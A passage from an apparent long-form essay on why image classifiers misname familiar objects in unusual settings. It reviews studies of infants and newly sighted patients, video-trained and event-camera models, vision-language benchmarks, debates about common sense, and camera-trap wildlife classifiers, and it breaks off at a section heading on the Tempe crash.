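It isn't clear that infants learn any of this. Kellman and Spelke thought that object perception might depend on an inborn idea of what an object is. If so, a network would not acquire object perception from video alone. Newborns appear to see the moving rod as separate pieces, which suggests that the ability to see it as one object develops in the first months, either through learning or as the brain matures.

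Young infants can also use cues other than motion. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, cite work by Amy Needham and others in which infants of four and a half months used features to organise still displays, contrary to the earlier claims. Some of Kellman and Spelke's infants were older than that, so the choice of display must matter as well as age. Infants also do better when the block is narrow, according to the review *The development of contour processing*, which still regards motion as a possible scaffold for the cues that infants learn to use later. Motion may well come first, but other cues could start to work within a few weeks.

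### People who gained sight late

Older children and adults who gain sight after years of blindness are new to seeing, as infants are, but they can describe what they see, which infants can't.

Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness*, studied three people in India who had been blind from birth, starting soon after they were treated. Most people can divide a still picture into objects using cues such as a line that continues smoothly behind something else, but these cues were largely ineffective for these three people. Motion helped them much more, because it let them join the parts of an object into a whole. It also helped them build representations that they could then use to recognise objects in still pictures. After 10 to 18 months of seeing, they could divide up many still images without motion.

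These people at first relied on motion to recognise objects, but later relied on it much less. We would expect this order if motion teaches a viewer how to interpret photographs. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, an overview of the programme that treats and studies such patients, concludes that motion helps the visual system learn rules it can use even on static images.

The order alone doesn't prove that motion taught the three people to divide up still pictures. They saw both moving and still things throughout, so they might have learned from the still ones. A real test would need someone who gained sight in a world without motion, which nobody could arrange. The review *Motion perception* adds that there was no firm evidence of complete blindness from birth, so some of the patients' abilities may date from earlier sight.

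The same review describes a man, M.M., who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it 40 years later. He did well on many motion tasks, such as recognising a moving body, but had severe difficulty with many other visual tasks. Seeing motion is evidently not enough to restore the rest of vision.

People treated late for blindness seem to have less trouble with colour. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* reviews cases in which abilities were tested at least six months after treatment and compared with those of typically developing people. Judgements of colour and brightness tended to fall within the normal range, as did recognition of simple flat shapes. The people studied by Ostrovsky and colleagues instead had difficulty deciding which regions of a picture go together. This is closer to the problem of separating a sheep from its surroundings than to the problem of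 naming an orange sheep.

### What toddlers see and what networks learn from it

Researchers have fitted young children with head-mounted cameras to record how they see objects. A toddler has short arms and brings toys close to the face, so one toy often fills much of the view, and the child turns it and sees it from many sides. A parent sitting opposite sees more toys at once, and each looks smaller. In 2018 Sven Bambach and colleagues trained networks on frames from toddlers' or parents' head cameras, and those trained on the toddlers' frames recognised the toys better. This suggests that large, varied views of an object help learning. The study is weaker evidence about motion, because the networks received the frames as separate pictures. It also tested recognition of 24 familiar toys rather than objects in strange places or colours.

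Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video recorded from a single child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words the child heard. The network matched a word to the correct picture out of four 61.6% of the time when the pictures came from the child's surroundings, compared with 25% for guessing. When the pictures showed single objects on a white background, it was right only 34.7% of the time. The white background may account for part of that drop, but the objects were also new and the list of words was different. Neither test changed an object's colour.

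Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained models on 200 hours of video from one child's camera, without words. On average, their best models reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet. They were also less centred on objects than models trained on all of ImageNet, the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis. ImageNet's photographers had put the object in the middle of the picture, whereas a child's camera often points at nothing in particular. The 70% figure is an average over many tasks, so it does not show how these models would handle a familiar object on an unusual background.

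These models learned from a child's footage one frame at a time, so they had no direct access to motion. Later in 2024, Orhan and colleagues trained some models on short clips and others on single images from the same recordings. The models trained on clips had more accurate and more robust representations of objects. This is the best support for the hypothesis from machines, because both sets of models had seen the same objects and rooms. But robustness covers many kinds of change to a picture, and the result does not separate out the effect of unusual backgrounds or colours.

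Video models have since become much larger. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts. Its main tests covered recognising and anticipating actions and planning a robot's movements. They don't measure whether it can identify an object in an unusual scene, such as a sheep in a kitchen.

### Objects from unusual viewpoints

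If a lack of varied viewpoints seriously handicaps classifiers, they should do worse when a familiar object is upside down or seen from above. Andrei Barbu and colleagues built *ObjectNet* in 2019 to test this. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with random instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 pictures show 313 kinds of object, and 113 of these also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, the classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

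Both the background and the viewpoint changed in the pictures, so the overall fall in accuracy can't be attributed to viewpoint alone. The objects kept their colours.

Later scores on *ObjectNet* are the strongest objection to the hypothesis. In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both were 76.2% accurate on ImageNet, but on *ObjectNet* CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. In 2022 Google's CoCa reached 82.7%. CLIP and CoCa learned from still images paired with text or labels, so most of the original deficit disappeared without training on motion.

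A defender of the hypothesis could reply that hundreds of millions of photographs show most common objects from most sides, and so partly substitute for video, though very inefficiently. This is probably true of chairs and mugs but less likely to be true of sheep in cars, and CLIP's scores still fell on animals against uncommon backgrounds.

### A camera that records changes in brightness

An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, rather than ordinary frames, so a blank wall produces no signals and the edge of a moving object produces a stream of them. This might seem well suited to giving a network experience of motion.

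*The Shape of Events*, from September 2026, used such data to train an image classifier. One network, the teacher, first learned from event recordings of the ImageNet photographs. A second, the student, learned from the ordinary colour photographs and was also trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each label, a method called distillation. The researchers then tested the student on ordinary photographs, grey ones and photographs with every hue rotated by the same angle.

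They also trained students with other teachers. One teacher was trained only on drawings of the edges in each photograph, which a standard program had extracted. The table gives percentage accuracy, and the hue column is an average over ten angles, including zero.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Rotated hues | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| With the event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
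| With the edge-drawing teacher | 71.1 | 66.1 | 65.1 |

The event-camera student's accuracy fell by 4.3 points on the hue test, compared with 12.1 for the network trained only on photographs. But the student was 4.2 points less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it led by 3.6 points on the hue test. That lead shrank to 1.8 points when the researchers repeated the training with a stronger modern recipe.

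This result is about colour and has little to do with motion. The event recordings came from a camera pointed at still photographs on a monitor. Because a monitor is flat, the sheep and the hillside behind it shifted by the same amount, so there was no parallax. The edge drawings contain no motion, yet their student did slightly better on both colour tests than the student of the event recordings. The most likely explanation is that both teachers had learned without colour, so their students relied on it less. Another teacher learned from the difference between two slightly shifted and recoloured copies of a photograph, which imitates what an event camera records. Its student scored 58.4% on rotated hues, worse than the ordinary network.

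The student networks of the event-camera teacher relied more on shape. When a picture's outline and texture suggested different objects, they classified it by outline 37.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary network, 27.0% for the edge-drawing student and about 96% for people. The study did not test unusual backgrounds or objects recoloured on their own.

### Looking more than once

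People also move their eyes, even when looking at a photograph. They look at one part, form an idea of what it shows and look elsewhere to check it. A typical vision-language model encodes the picture once, though it can return to different parts of the encoding as it writes its answer.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models could do 17 tasks that need repeated looking, such as following a rope through a tangle, counting the separate fields in an aerial view and finding every patch with a given outline. A program generated the shapes and positions at random so that no short description would contain the answer. An image generator then turned each layout into a realistic picture. Each task had five pictures.

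| | Correct, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Three people, average | 81.7 (96.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (10.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 (5.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (4.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 (3.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (2.4%) |

The differences between the models are too small to rank them, but the gap between models and people is clear. GPT-5.5 got two questions right without the picture, and also two with the picture but without reasoning first. The highest level of reasoning cost nearly a hundred times as much and added seven correct answers. On three tasks that involved following a path and listing what lay along it, no model completed any path, and most went wrong within the first step or two. Stronger models have come out since.

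The models did better when they could write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5 then solved 43 of the 85, GPT-5.5 solved 32 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 21. The models took 12 to 15 minutes per picture, while people took about half a minute. The models also often failed to detect when a program had marked a shadow as a path.

This weakness can't explain the errors on the sheep, because people can usually name a large, clear animal at a glance. It may explain some of the errors on extra legs and stripes, which need careful counting. The shapes in the exam were arbitrary and had no usual number, so a model could fail there without any expectation biasing its answer. The exam also doesn't show that motion in training would have helped, because no two models differed only in whether their training included motion.

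### What a decisive comparison would hold constant

Motion is only one of many differences between people and classifiers, which also differ in how many pictures they have seen, what the pictures showed and how they learn. A fair test of motion's effect would compare two networks of the same design and size, trained for the same time on the same frames. One would receive the frames in order and the other shuffled, with no indication of which frames belonged together. Any difference in their performance would then be due to the links between frames.

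The argument about the two weights suggests varying the footage as well. In half of it, each animal would stay in one setting, and in the other half it would move between settings, with the number of animals and settings kept equal. The hypothesis and its main rival, that variety is what matters, predict different results:

| Footage | If links between frames matter | If only variety matters |
|---|---|---|
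| One setting per animal, in order | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| One setting per animal, shuffled | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| Several settings per animal, in order | Large benefit | Large benefit |
| Several settings per animal, shuffled | Little benefit | Large benefit |

Only the last row distinguishes the two. Few frames could have labels, because labelling every frame would link the shuffled pictures of a sheep as effectively as the video does.

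The test pictures should be stills, since the sheep photographs were. The background swaps of Xiao and colleagues would work, as would pictures in which only the animal is recoloured. Training on ordered footage should help less with the recoloured animals, unless the footage included animals whose colour changed. The comparison by Orhan and colleagues already held the recordings constant, so it mainly lacks control over when the background changes and a test with objects in the wrong place.

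## Tests of common sense about scenes

A classifier that labels a held lamb "sheep" identifies the animal but nothing else about the scene. A person looking at the same photograph would also notice that someone is carrying the lamb, might guess that it is sick or orphaned, and would find it odd if the setting were a kitchen. Common-sense scene understanding here means knowing what the objects are, how they relate, what could have led to the scene and what is odd about it.

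Writers on AI often cite mislabelled objects as evidence that programs lack common sense. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) collects several such arguments, which also cite mistakes by language models and self-driving cars. It adds that people who call for AI with common sense do not clearly explain what having it would mean.

### Two meanings of common sense

"Common sense" can mean a stock of typical facts, such as that sheep are white and live in fields, or the ability to cope when those facts don't hold. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) covers both. It counts as common sense the facts that an average adult knows and a general grasp of how objects and people behave. It also argues that a system without common sense can't behave reasonably in unforeseen situations. One of its examples is the question of whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, which people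 can answer without having seen one try.

Knowledge of what is typical can cause the sheep errors. In *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026) treat common sense as background knowledge that a system combines with the picture, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with the evidence. When a person holds a lamb, as in the earlier example, the knowledge that people more often hold dogs can then outweigh the lamb's appearance.

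The survey uses a horse with some zebra stripes on its face to show how such knowledge can help. A model might call the horse a zebra because of the stripes, but it could use the ranch and the other horses nearby to correct the mistake. The same knowledge would count against the right answer if a real zebra were standing on the ranch.

The second kind of common sense, which depends on knowing what can happen rather than what usually happens, would prevent these errors. Someone who knows that wool can be dyed, and that dye doesn't change the animal, can accept that a sheep is orange while still believing that most sheep are white.

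Test designers use "common sense" in two ways. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, use it for learned associations, such as fish with water, and treat it as a source of error. Other researchers use it for the ability to notice that a fish is out of water, so the same model could have too much common sense by one definition and too little by the other.

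### The argument from missing models of the world

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) illustrates its argument with news photographs captioned by NeuralTalk2, the program behind much of Shane's thread. The program described an airliner in the middle of a crash as a plane parked at an airport. *What it means for a machine to learn or think* (Tiwari, 2017) explains that the program detected the key objects in such pictures but missed the physical forces, the people's mental states and the causal relationships.

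Lake and colleagues argue that people learn by building models of how things work, whereas most neural networks of the time only recognised patterns. Such a model represents causes, so a person can use it to predict, explain and imagine things as well as name them. Someone who sees one unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can recognise others like it, pick out its parts and sketch new versions. A network trained on ImageNet gets hundreds or thousands of examples of each category but learns only to name the category.

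They also give a reason why patterns might never be enough. Suppose one person is walking towards a box and another blocks the way. A program could learn the rule that people who block others are unfriendly. But if the box contains something harmful that the first person doesn't know about, the second person is helping. If the first person knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. Every variation needs another exception to the rule, while a viewer who works out what each person knows and wants can handle them all. By the same argument, a classifier would need separate exceptions for sheep in kitchens, in cars and on leashes.

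As evidence that models help, Lake and colleagues describe their own program, which represents each handwritten character as a short procedure for drawing it. After seeing one example of a new character, it recognised other examples as well as people did, and better than the deep networks it was compared with. Handwriting is a favourable case, though, because a few pen strokes produce the whole image, and nobody has an equally simple procedure for producing photographs of sheep.

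In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) similarly concludes from errors people wouldn't make that deep-learning systems don't understand their data, at least in the human sense. Mitchell gives shortcut learning as one reason they fail in new situations, and leaves open whether more data and larger networks would be enough. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which reports on a talk Mitchell gave, goes further and lists among common fallacies the belief that a program can extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. The studies of motion and viewpoint don't settle whether such interaction is necessary, since none of them let a network act on its visual input.

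### Skewed data, weak perception and later progress

NeuralTalk2 recognised the airliner but got the event wrong, whereas the programs in Shane's thread misidentified the sheep. A skewed set of training photographs or weak perception may be enough to explain an error in naming. Skewed data could also explain the airliner caption, because NeuralTalk2 learned its captions from COCO, which probably contains many parked planes and few or no crashes.

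A second reply is that later systems improved even though nobody built models of the world into them. Scores on the test with extra legs and stripes, for example, rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. Mahmud and colleagues describe how researchers first used hand-made databases of facts, then had systems look them up. Since 2022 they have mostly relied on large models that absorb such knowledge in training.

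This progress is evidence that developers need not build in models of the world by hand, though the systems may have learned such models in training. Lake and colleagues had accepted that enough training might approximate an infant's reasoning about other people, but they doubted that the result would carry over to changed settings unless the system had learned real concepts of agents and goals. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well systems can apply what they learned in familiar scenes to unfamiliar ones.

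The two sides predict different results for some tests:

| Test | If models of the world are missing | If perception is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system a correct description of the picture in words | It still can't explain what is odd | It explains much more |
| Let it enlarge parts of the picture | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| Ask questions that need no knowledge of the world | Few errors | Many errors |

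If skewed training data causes the errors instead, they should be more common for whatever was rare in training and should decrease when the training data is more varied. The explanations can also be true together, in which case each test should show a partial effect.

### Explaining what is strange

In 2023 Nitzan Bitton-Guetta and colleagues released *WHOOPS!*, a collection of pictures that designers made with image generators to defy common sense. One shows Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. The main task is to explain what is strange about each picture, which requires more than naming the objects. The Einstein picture, for example, is strange because he died before smartphones existed.

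The systems of the time did far worse than people. But GPT-3, a language model that couldn't process pictures, explained many more of them from a person's description than from a machine's. This fits the prediction in the first row of the table, because the model had much of the knowledge it needed but couldn't use it without a good description. A person's description might also hint at the answer, since people tend to mention whatever strikes them as odd.

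More recently, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could find mistakes in furniture assembly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the test in *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* ("teaching AI to find fault"). The testers deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture and took 60 photographs at various stages of assembly. Models received each photograph with the official instructions, a tool for enlarging the image and the ability to run programs. They had to judge whether there was a mistake, identify the step where it happened and describe it.

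Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in November 2025, scored 28%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5 61%. With 60 photographs, chance could shift a score by about 10 points, which is too little to explain the 52-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini and Qwen models almost always answered that something was wrong, while earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic often found no mistake.

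This test is easier than *WHOOPS!* in one way, because the instructions show what the furniture should look like. A model with no prior information about bookcases could still compare the furniture with the instructions. To detect that a lamb is out of place in a kitchen, a model needs prior information about what kitchens usually contain.

### Pictures that break several kinds of expectation

Lin and colleagues' test, ContraSense, appeared in November 2026. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of impossible or unlikely scenes, an image generator drew them, and five people checked the results. They kept 4,698 of the 18,000 candidates. The scenes include a boat in a bathroom, a purple lion, a cat larger than a house, a floating piano and a burning ice cube.

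Each picture comes with six questions, each with five possible answers. The questions cover an object's category, its colour, the number of objects, whether an object is counterintuitive, how two objects relate in space, and which description matches the strangest thing in the picture. The main score counts a picture as correct only if the model answers all six questions correctly. The paper gives 4,698 as the number of both pictures and questions.

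| Model | Ordinary pictures | ContraSense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 81.7% | 37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0% | 35.9% |

People scored 96.0% on the strange pictures. All eight models date from 2024 to April 2025. The newest was about a year and a half old when the test appeared, so the results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

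The strict scoring also makes the gap look larger, as it did in *COLORBENCH*. If errors were scattered at random, 92% accuracy on individual questions would mean getting all six right about 61% of the time. People's 96% on all six would correspond to about 99% on individual questions.

The errors followed a pattern, however. Lin and colleagues separately scored some questions whose answers defied expectation, and GPT-4.1 got 45% of these right. It matched the strange feature to its description 72% of the time, but named the right colour only 35% of the time and correctly judged whether an object was counterintuitive 31% of the time. Guessing would score 20%. The colour result is surprisingly low, given how well much smaller models named false colours in the strawberry test, but that test showed objects alone on white backgrounds and its questions weren't multiple choice.

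The multiple-choice format also caused some errors. Most of the models chose the first and third options too often and the last too rarely. GPT-4.1 chose the last option about 63% as often as it would have without this bias. When the scoring program found no letter in a reply, it counted the answer as A.

Objects in unlikely surroundings, the category closest to the sheep in the kitchen, were among the easier ones. GPT-4.1 scored 62% on these, 59% on wrong colours and other attributes, and 45% on objects in an impossible state or use, such as the burning ice.

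Lin and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random noise. On ordinary scenes, models still correctly answered one type of question, about what an object was for, more than 95% of the time on average, because typical facts were enough to answer it. On the strange scenes, the corresponding question asked about the oddity, and the models did much worse without the picture. Because the two questions differ, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of strangeness, but it does show that a high score on ordinary scenes can be weak evidence about a model's vision.

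### Inferring what the picture does not show

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests scene understanding beyond naming objects. Its 522 questions, released in October 2026, cover 288 pictures and 234 videos. The questions include whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and why a person stops running after a bus. Answers are free text, and a language model marks them against a list of required points.

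Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so typical facts alone were rarely enough to answer the questions.

The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something not shown and 5% to reasoning from facts the model had got right. Perception was the largest category, even though reviewers had rejected questions that required only perception.

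The categories are broader than their names suggest. "Perception" includes judging whether a car would fit into a gap, which is very different from naming the car. "Inference" includes overlooking a decisive visual cue, which accounts for 21% of all failures and could reasonably count as perception. Moving it there would raise perception from 53% to 74% of failures and lower inference from 41% to 20%. An early mistake may also hide a later one. If a model misjudges the size of the gap, there is no way to tell whether it would have drawn the right conclusion from the correct size.

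A test with software tools gives better evidence than the sorting. On 388 of the questions, the researchers let four models use the tools to inspect the material repeatedly. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%, while GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score, 59.3%. Across the four models, failures due to a missed cue fell from 154 to 110, but failures in which a model mistook an overlap in the flat picture for objects lining up in depth fell only from 102 to 101.

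Enlarging the picture therefore helped considerably, as we would expect if weak perception caused the errors. But the tools also gave the models many more steps to reason, so closer inspection may not explain all of the improvement. More than 40% of the answers were still wrong, and Lake and Mitchell could fairly cite the depth errors as support, because a system that treats a photograph as a flat pattern would be expected to make them.

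### Easy questions asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Google's test, released in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

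Random errors would account for much of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time on single tries would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. Consistency still matters for judging understanding, because a person who can count four mugs in one picture doesn't usually fail on a nearly identical one. Such failures suggest that the model's method is fragile even when its answer is right.

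Only 16 of the test's 544 questions are in its category for common sense and physical reasoning, and many others are about arithmetic or following instructions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

### Why the scores differ

All these tests consist of questions that people find easy, yet the best models score anywhere from 54% to 98%. The differences in design explain much of this:

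| Test | Choice of questions | Best model | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraSense | Scenes that defy expectation | GPT-4.1, from April 2025 | All six answers about a picture | 60% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | The answer isn't visible and needs inferring | GPT-6 Astra, from 2026 | Every required point in one answer | 54% |
| Humanity's First Exam | At least one model had failed on the original version | Top five of 18 | One answer | 96–98% |
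| Humanity's First Exam | Same | Same | Repeated answers to all four variants | 86% on average |

Model age can't explain all the variation in scores, because a single model's scores also vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on the furniture test and 54% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.5% on Humanity's Sixth Sense but only 3.5% on the exam by Zhang and colleagues that required following ropes and counting fields.

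Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores either. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models three tries at each question and counted it as solved if any try was right, but GPT-6 Astra still scored only 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting questions. The 522 questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense have 723 required points, or about 1.4 each, so requiring answers to meet every point can't have lowered the scores much.

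The choice of questions probably matters most. Su and colleagues kept only questions that three people all answered correctly, then removed those that models already answered reliably. Kelly and colleagues used a much weaker filter. They kept an original question if any of five models, including the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so a question could pass even if stronger models nearly always answered it correctly. So none of these percentages estimates how often a model misunderstands an ordinary photograph.

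HumanSightBench also provides the test in the last row of the table of predictions. Its reviewers rejected questions that required knowledge of the world, yet GPT-6 Astra failed on a third of those that remained, so missing common sense probably did not cause those failures. Because the researchers had removed the questions that models found easy, the result shows that weak perception can cause errors, but not what share of all errors it causes.

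Mitchell also warns that researchers often name a test after the skill they hope it measures. When programs outscored people on a test of "reading comprehension", journalists claimed that computers read better than people, although some programs had learned shortcuts to the answers. Low scores can mislead too, because a model may do badly on a test of "understanding" if it has trouble recognising what is in the image, tends to choose option A or is marked by a strict scoring rule.

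### What a wrong label can show

A wrong label shows that a system failed somewhere between the picture and the name, but not at which step. Naming is also only the first of the four parts of scene understanding. People often fail to name an object they glimpse in an unsuitable setting, even though they understand how the world works. Models can fail for a different reason, since they sometimes detect an extra leg but still give the usual count.

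The classifiers of 2018 chose labels from fixed lists, so they had no way to report that a lamb was out of place. The label they gave therefore adds little to what we already know from their design. A correct "sheep" would have been no better evidence of understanding, just as NeuralTalk2 correctly named the airplane but missed the crash.

A tester can learn more from a model that answers questions. If the model labels the held lamb a dog, the tester can ask whether the animal has paws or hooves, what would happen if the person let go, and whether anything in the picture is unusual. Suppose the model answers that the animal has paws and would jump down and run off, and that nothing is unusual. It is wrong about the paws, but its answers are consistent, as they would be if it had accurate information about dogs and had misidentified the animal. If it answers instead that the dog has hooves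 and a fleece and that nothing is unusual, it has failed to use evidence that the animal is not a dog. That failure would support Lake and Mitchell much more strongly than the label "dog" alone, especially if it occurred with many animals and in settings that were rare in the model's training data.

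## Observation in the field: wildlife cameras, driving and security cameras

Experiments with pasted elephants and generated toasters show that odd surroundings can cause errors, but not how often such surroundings occur where people use these systems or what consequences the errors have. Wildlife cameras provide the best evidence on frequency, because researchers have measured error rates at hundreds of them. The evidence on driving and security cameras comes mainly from single incidents, which show more about the consequences of errors than about how common they are.

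### Cows on a beach and 20 fixed cameras

The 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues opens with the two pictures of cows by the sea that a commercial service failed to name. The service's top five labels for one picture were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Its top five for the other included "mammal", with a score of 0.96, so it detected an animal but did not name the kind. "Cow" might have ranked sixth for either picture. Like Shane's sheep photographs, these are isolated cases.

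For a proper test, the researchers used camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph anything warm or moving that passes. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 15 categories of animal, such as bobcat, coyote and bird.

Fixed cameras come close to a natural experiment on the effect of background. Nobody chooses the moment or the angle, and each camera photographs every passing animal against the same scene. The 20 cameras were all in one region, so the same species also appeared against different backgrounds. A classifier that has learned what a bobcat looks like should recognise one about as well at a new camera as at a familiar one.

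A classifier can also do well at familiar cameras by learning the scenery, because each camera sees its own mix of species. Suppose 80% of the animals at one camera are opossums, compared with 5% at another. A network that recognises the rocks in a picture can use them to judge how likely an opossum is. At a new camera, the rocks don't provide this information, and they may mislead the network if they resemble those at a familiar one.

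Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at 10 of the cameras. They tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same cameras and on pictures from nine new ones. The cameras took up to five pictures in a burst, so the researchers also tried keeping only the network's most confident label from each burst. These are the error rates:

| What the network received | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
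|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole pictures, best of each burst | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animals, best of each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

On single pictures, the error rate more than doubled at new cameras, with or without cropping. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the wider background caused only part of it. The rest may come from the strip of background still inside the crop, or from other differences between cameras. Some used infrared light and others a white flash, and animals may pass at different distances and angles.

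Two of the errors at new cameras also seem to involve the animal's appearance more than its surroundings. The network labelled one bobcat a cat, and another, in an unfamiliar pose, a raccoon. The experiment therefore measures the whole drop in accuracy at new locations, and the change of background explains only part of it.

Finding an animal transferred much better to new cameras than naming it. Two detectors had a mean average precision of about 77% at familiar cameras and 70% to 71% at new ones. Using the most confident box from each burst of pictures, they reached about 85% at both. A burst gave the detectors more chances at a clear view but no information about motion, because they processed each picture separately.

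### Wildlife systems in 2025 and 2026

Many current systems therefore use a detector to find the animal and then a classifier to name it from a cropped image. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls detection broadly transferable and classification specific to a region, and concludes that developers need to test a model at unseen sites before anyone relies on it.

Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps published since 2020. Only 62% tested a system beyond its training data, and that share has not risen. Studies that measured the drop in performance reported losses of 6 to nearly 70 points, though they used different measures. Other work has found that classifiers trained on many sites transfer acceptably, and Alsini treats the conflict as unresolved.

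The best recent systems lose less accuracy than the 2018 network did. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested several on 20,212 British pictures from a volunteer project. DeepFaune, from a French consortium, labelled 91.4% of them correctly, and DeepFaune-UK, Fergus's fine-tuned version, 88.8%. SpeciesNet, trained on more than 65 million images, scored 73.4%. It often gave a broad label such as "animal" when its confidence was low, and many of those answers counted as wrong.

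DeepFaune-UK's average F1 score across species was 0.99 on its own test pictures and 0.85 on the volunteers' pictures, but this comparison exaggerates the loss. The first score measures only how well the system named animals already cropped out of the pictures, while the second includes the detector's mistakes. The second score also counts muntjac deer and red squirrels as much as any other species, though each had only three pictures. Without those two species, the average is about 0.91. The complete system scored 0.96 on whole pictures from its own archive, so a loss of about 0.05 is a fairer estimate.

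Versions of DeepFaune-UK trained on a tenth of the archive's cropped pictures did as well on the volunteers' pictures as versions trained on all of them. This fits the evidence that a larger collection with the same skew doesn't remove the problem.

DeepFaune-UK made an error similar to the one on Shane's empty hillsides. It reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 pictures that human reviewers had marked as empty, and it labelled 80 of those as sheep. The detector had usually drawn a box around background, and the classifier had to choose an animal because its list has no label for "nothing". A later version with a different classifier reported animals in exactly the same 848 pictures but called fewer of them sheep. The detector therefore caused the false alarms, and the classifier only determined which animal the system reported. However, when Fergus checked 48 of these pictures, at least five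 did contain an animal that the reviewers had missed.

A model's accuracy can vary greatly from one camera to another. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text, at 546 cameras, giving it a list of the species expected at each one. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

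What a fixed camera photographs changes over time as plants grow, snow falls and animals migrate. For 20 cameras, Jeon and colleagues retrained the model on each camera's past pictures and tested it on pictures from the next period. Simple retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, while a more careful method raised it to 82.2%. They attribute the drop partly to changes in backgrounds and species, and partly to having few, unevenly distributed examples.

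Some classifiers do transfer well. In *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment*, a puma classifier trained on cropped images from New Mexico performed strongly in California, where the backgrounds and cameras were different. Its training images came from 11 camera brands, which may have kept it from relying on the look of any one brand. But *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that camera-trap models often "learn the cameras as much as the animals".

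A system can also give context too little weight. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a camera-trap picture from Colombia in which ChatGPT identified a small mammal as a species whose known range ends in Panama, although the prompt gave the country. DeepFaune labelled two of the British pictures as a raccoon and a chamois, though neither species lives in Britain. Correct use of the location would have prevented all three errors.

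Paez Salamanca also tested GPT-5.2, since superseded, on 10,000 photographs of vertebrates that occur in Colombia. The model had to name a species even when its confidence was low. Accuracy was higher for species with more photographs on iNaturalist. For species near the low end, estimated accuracy was 41% for mammals and 6% to 12% for most other groups. This result concerns rarely photographed species in any surroundings, not just unusual ones.

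### The Tempe crash

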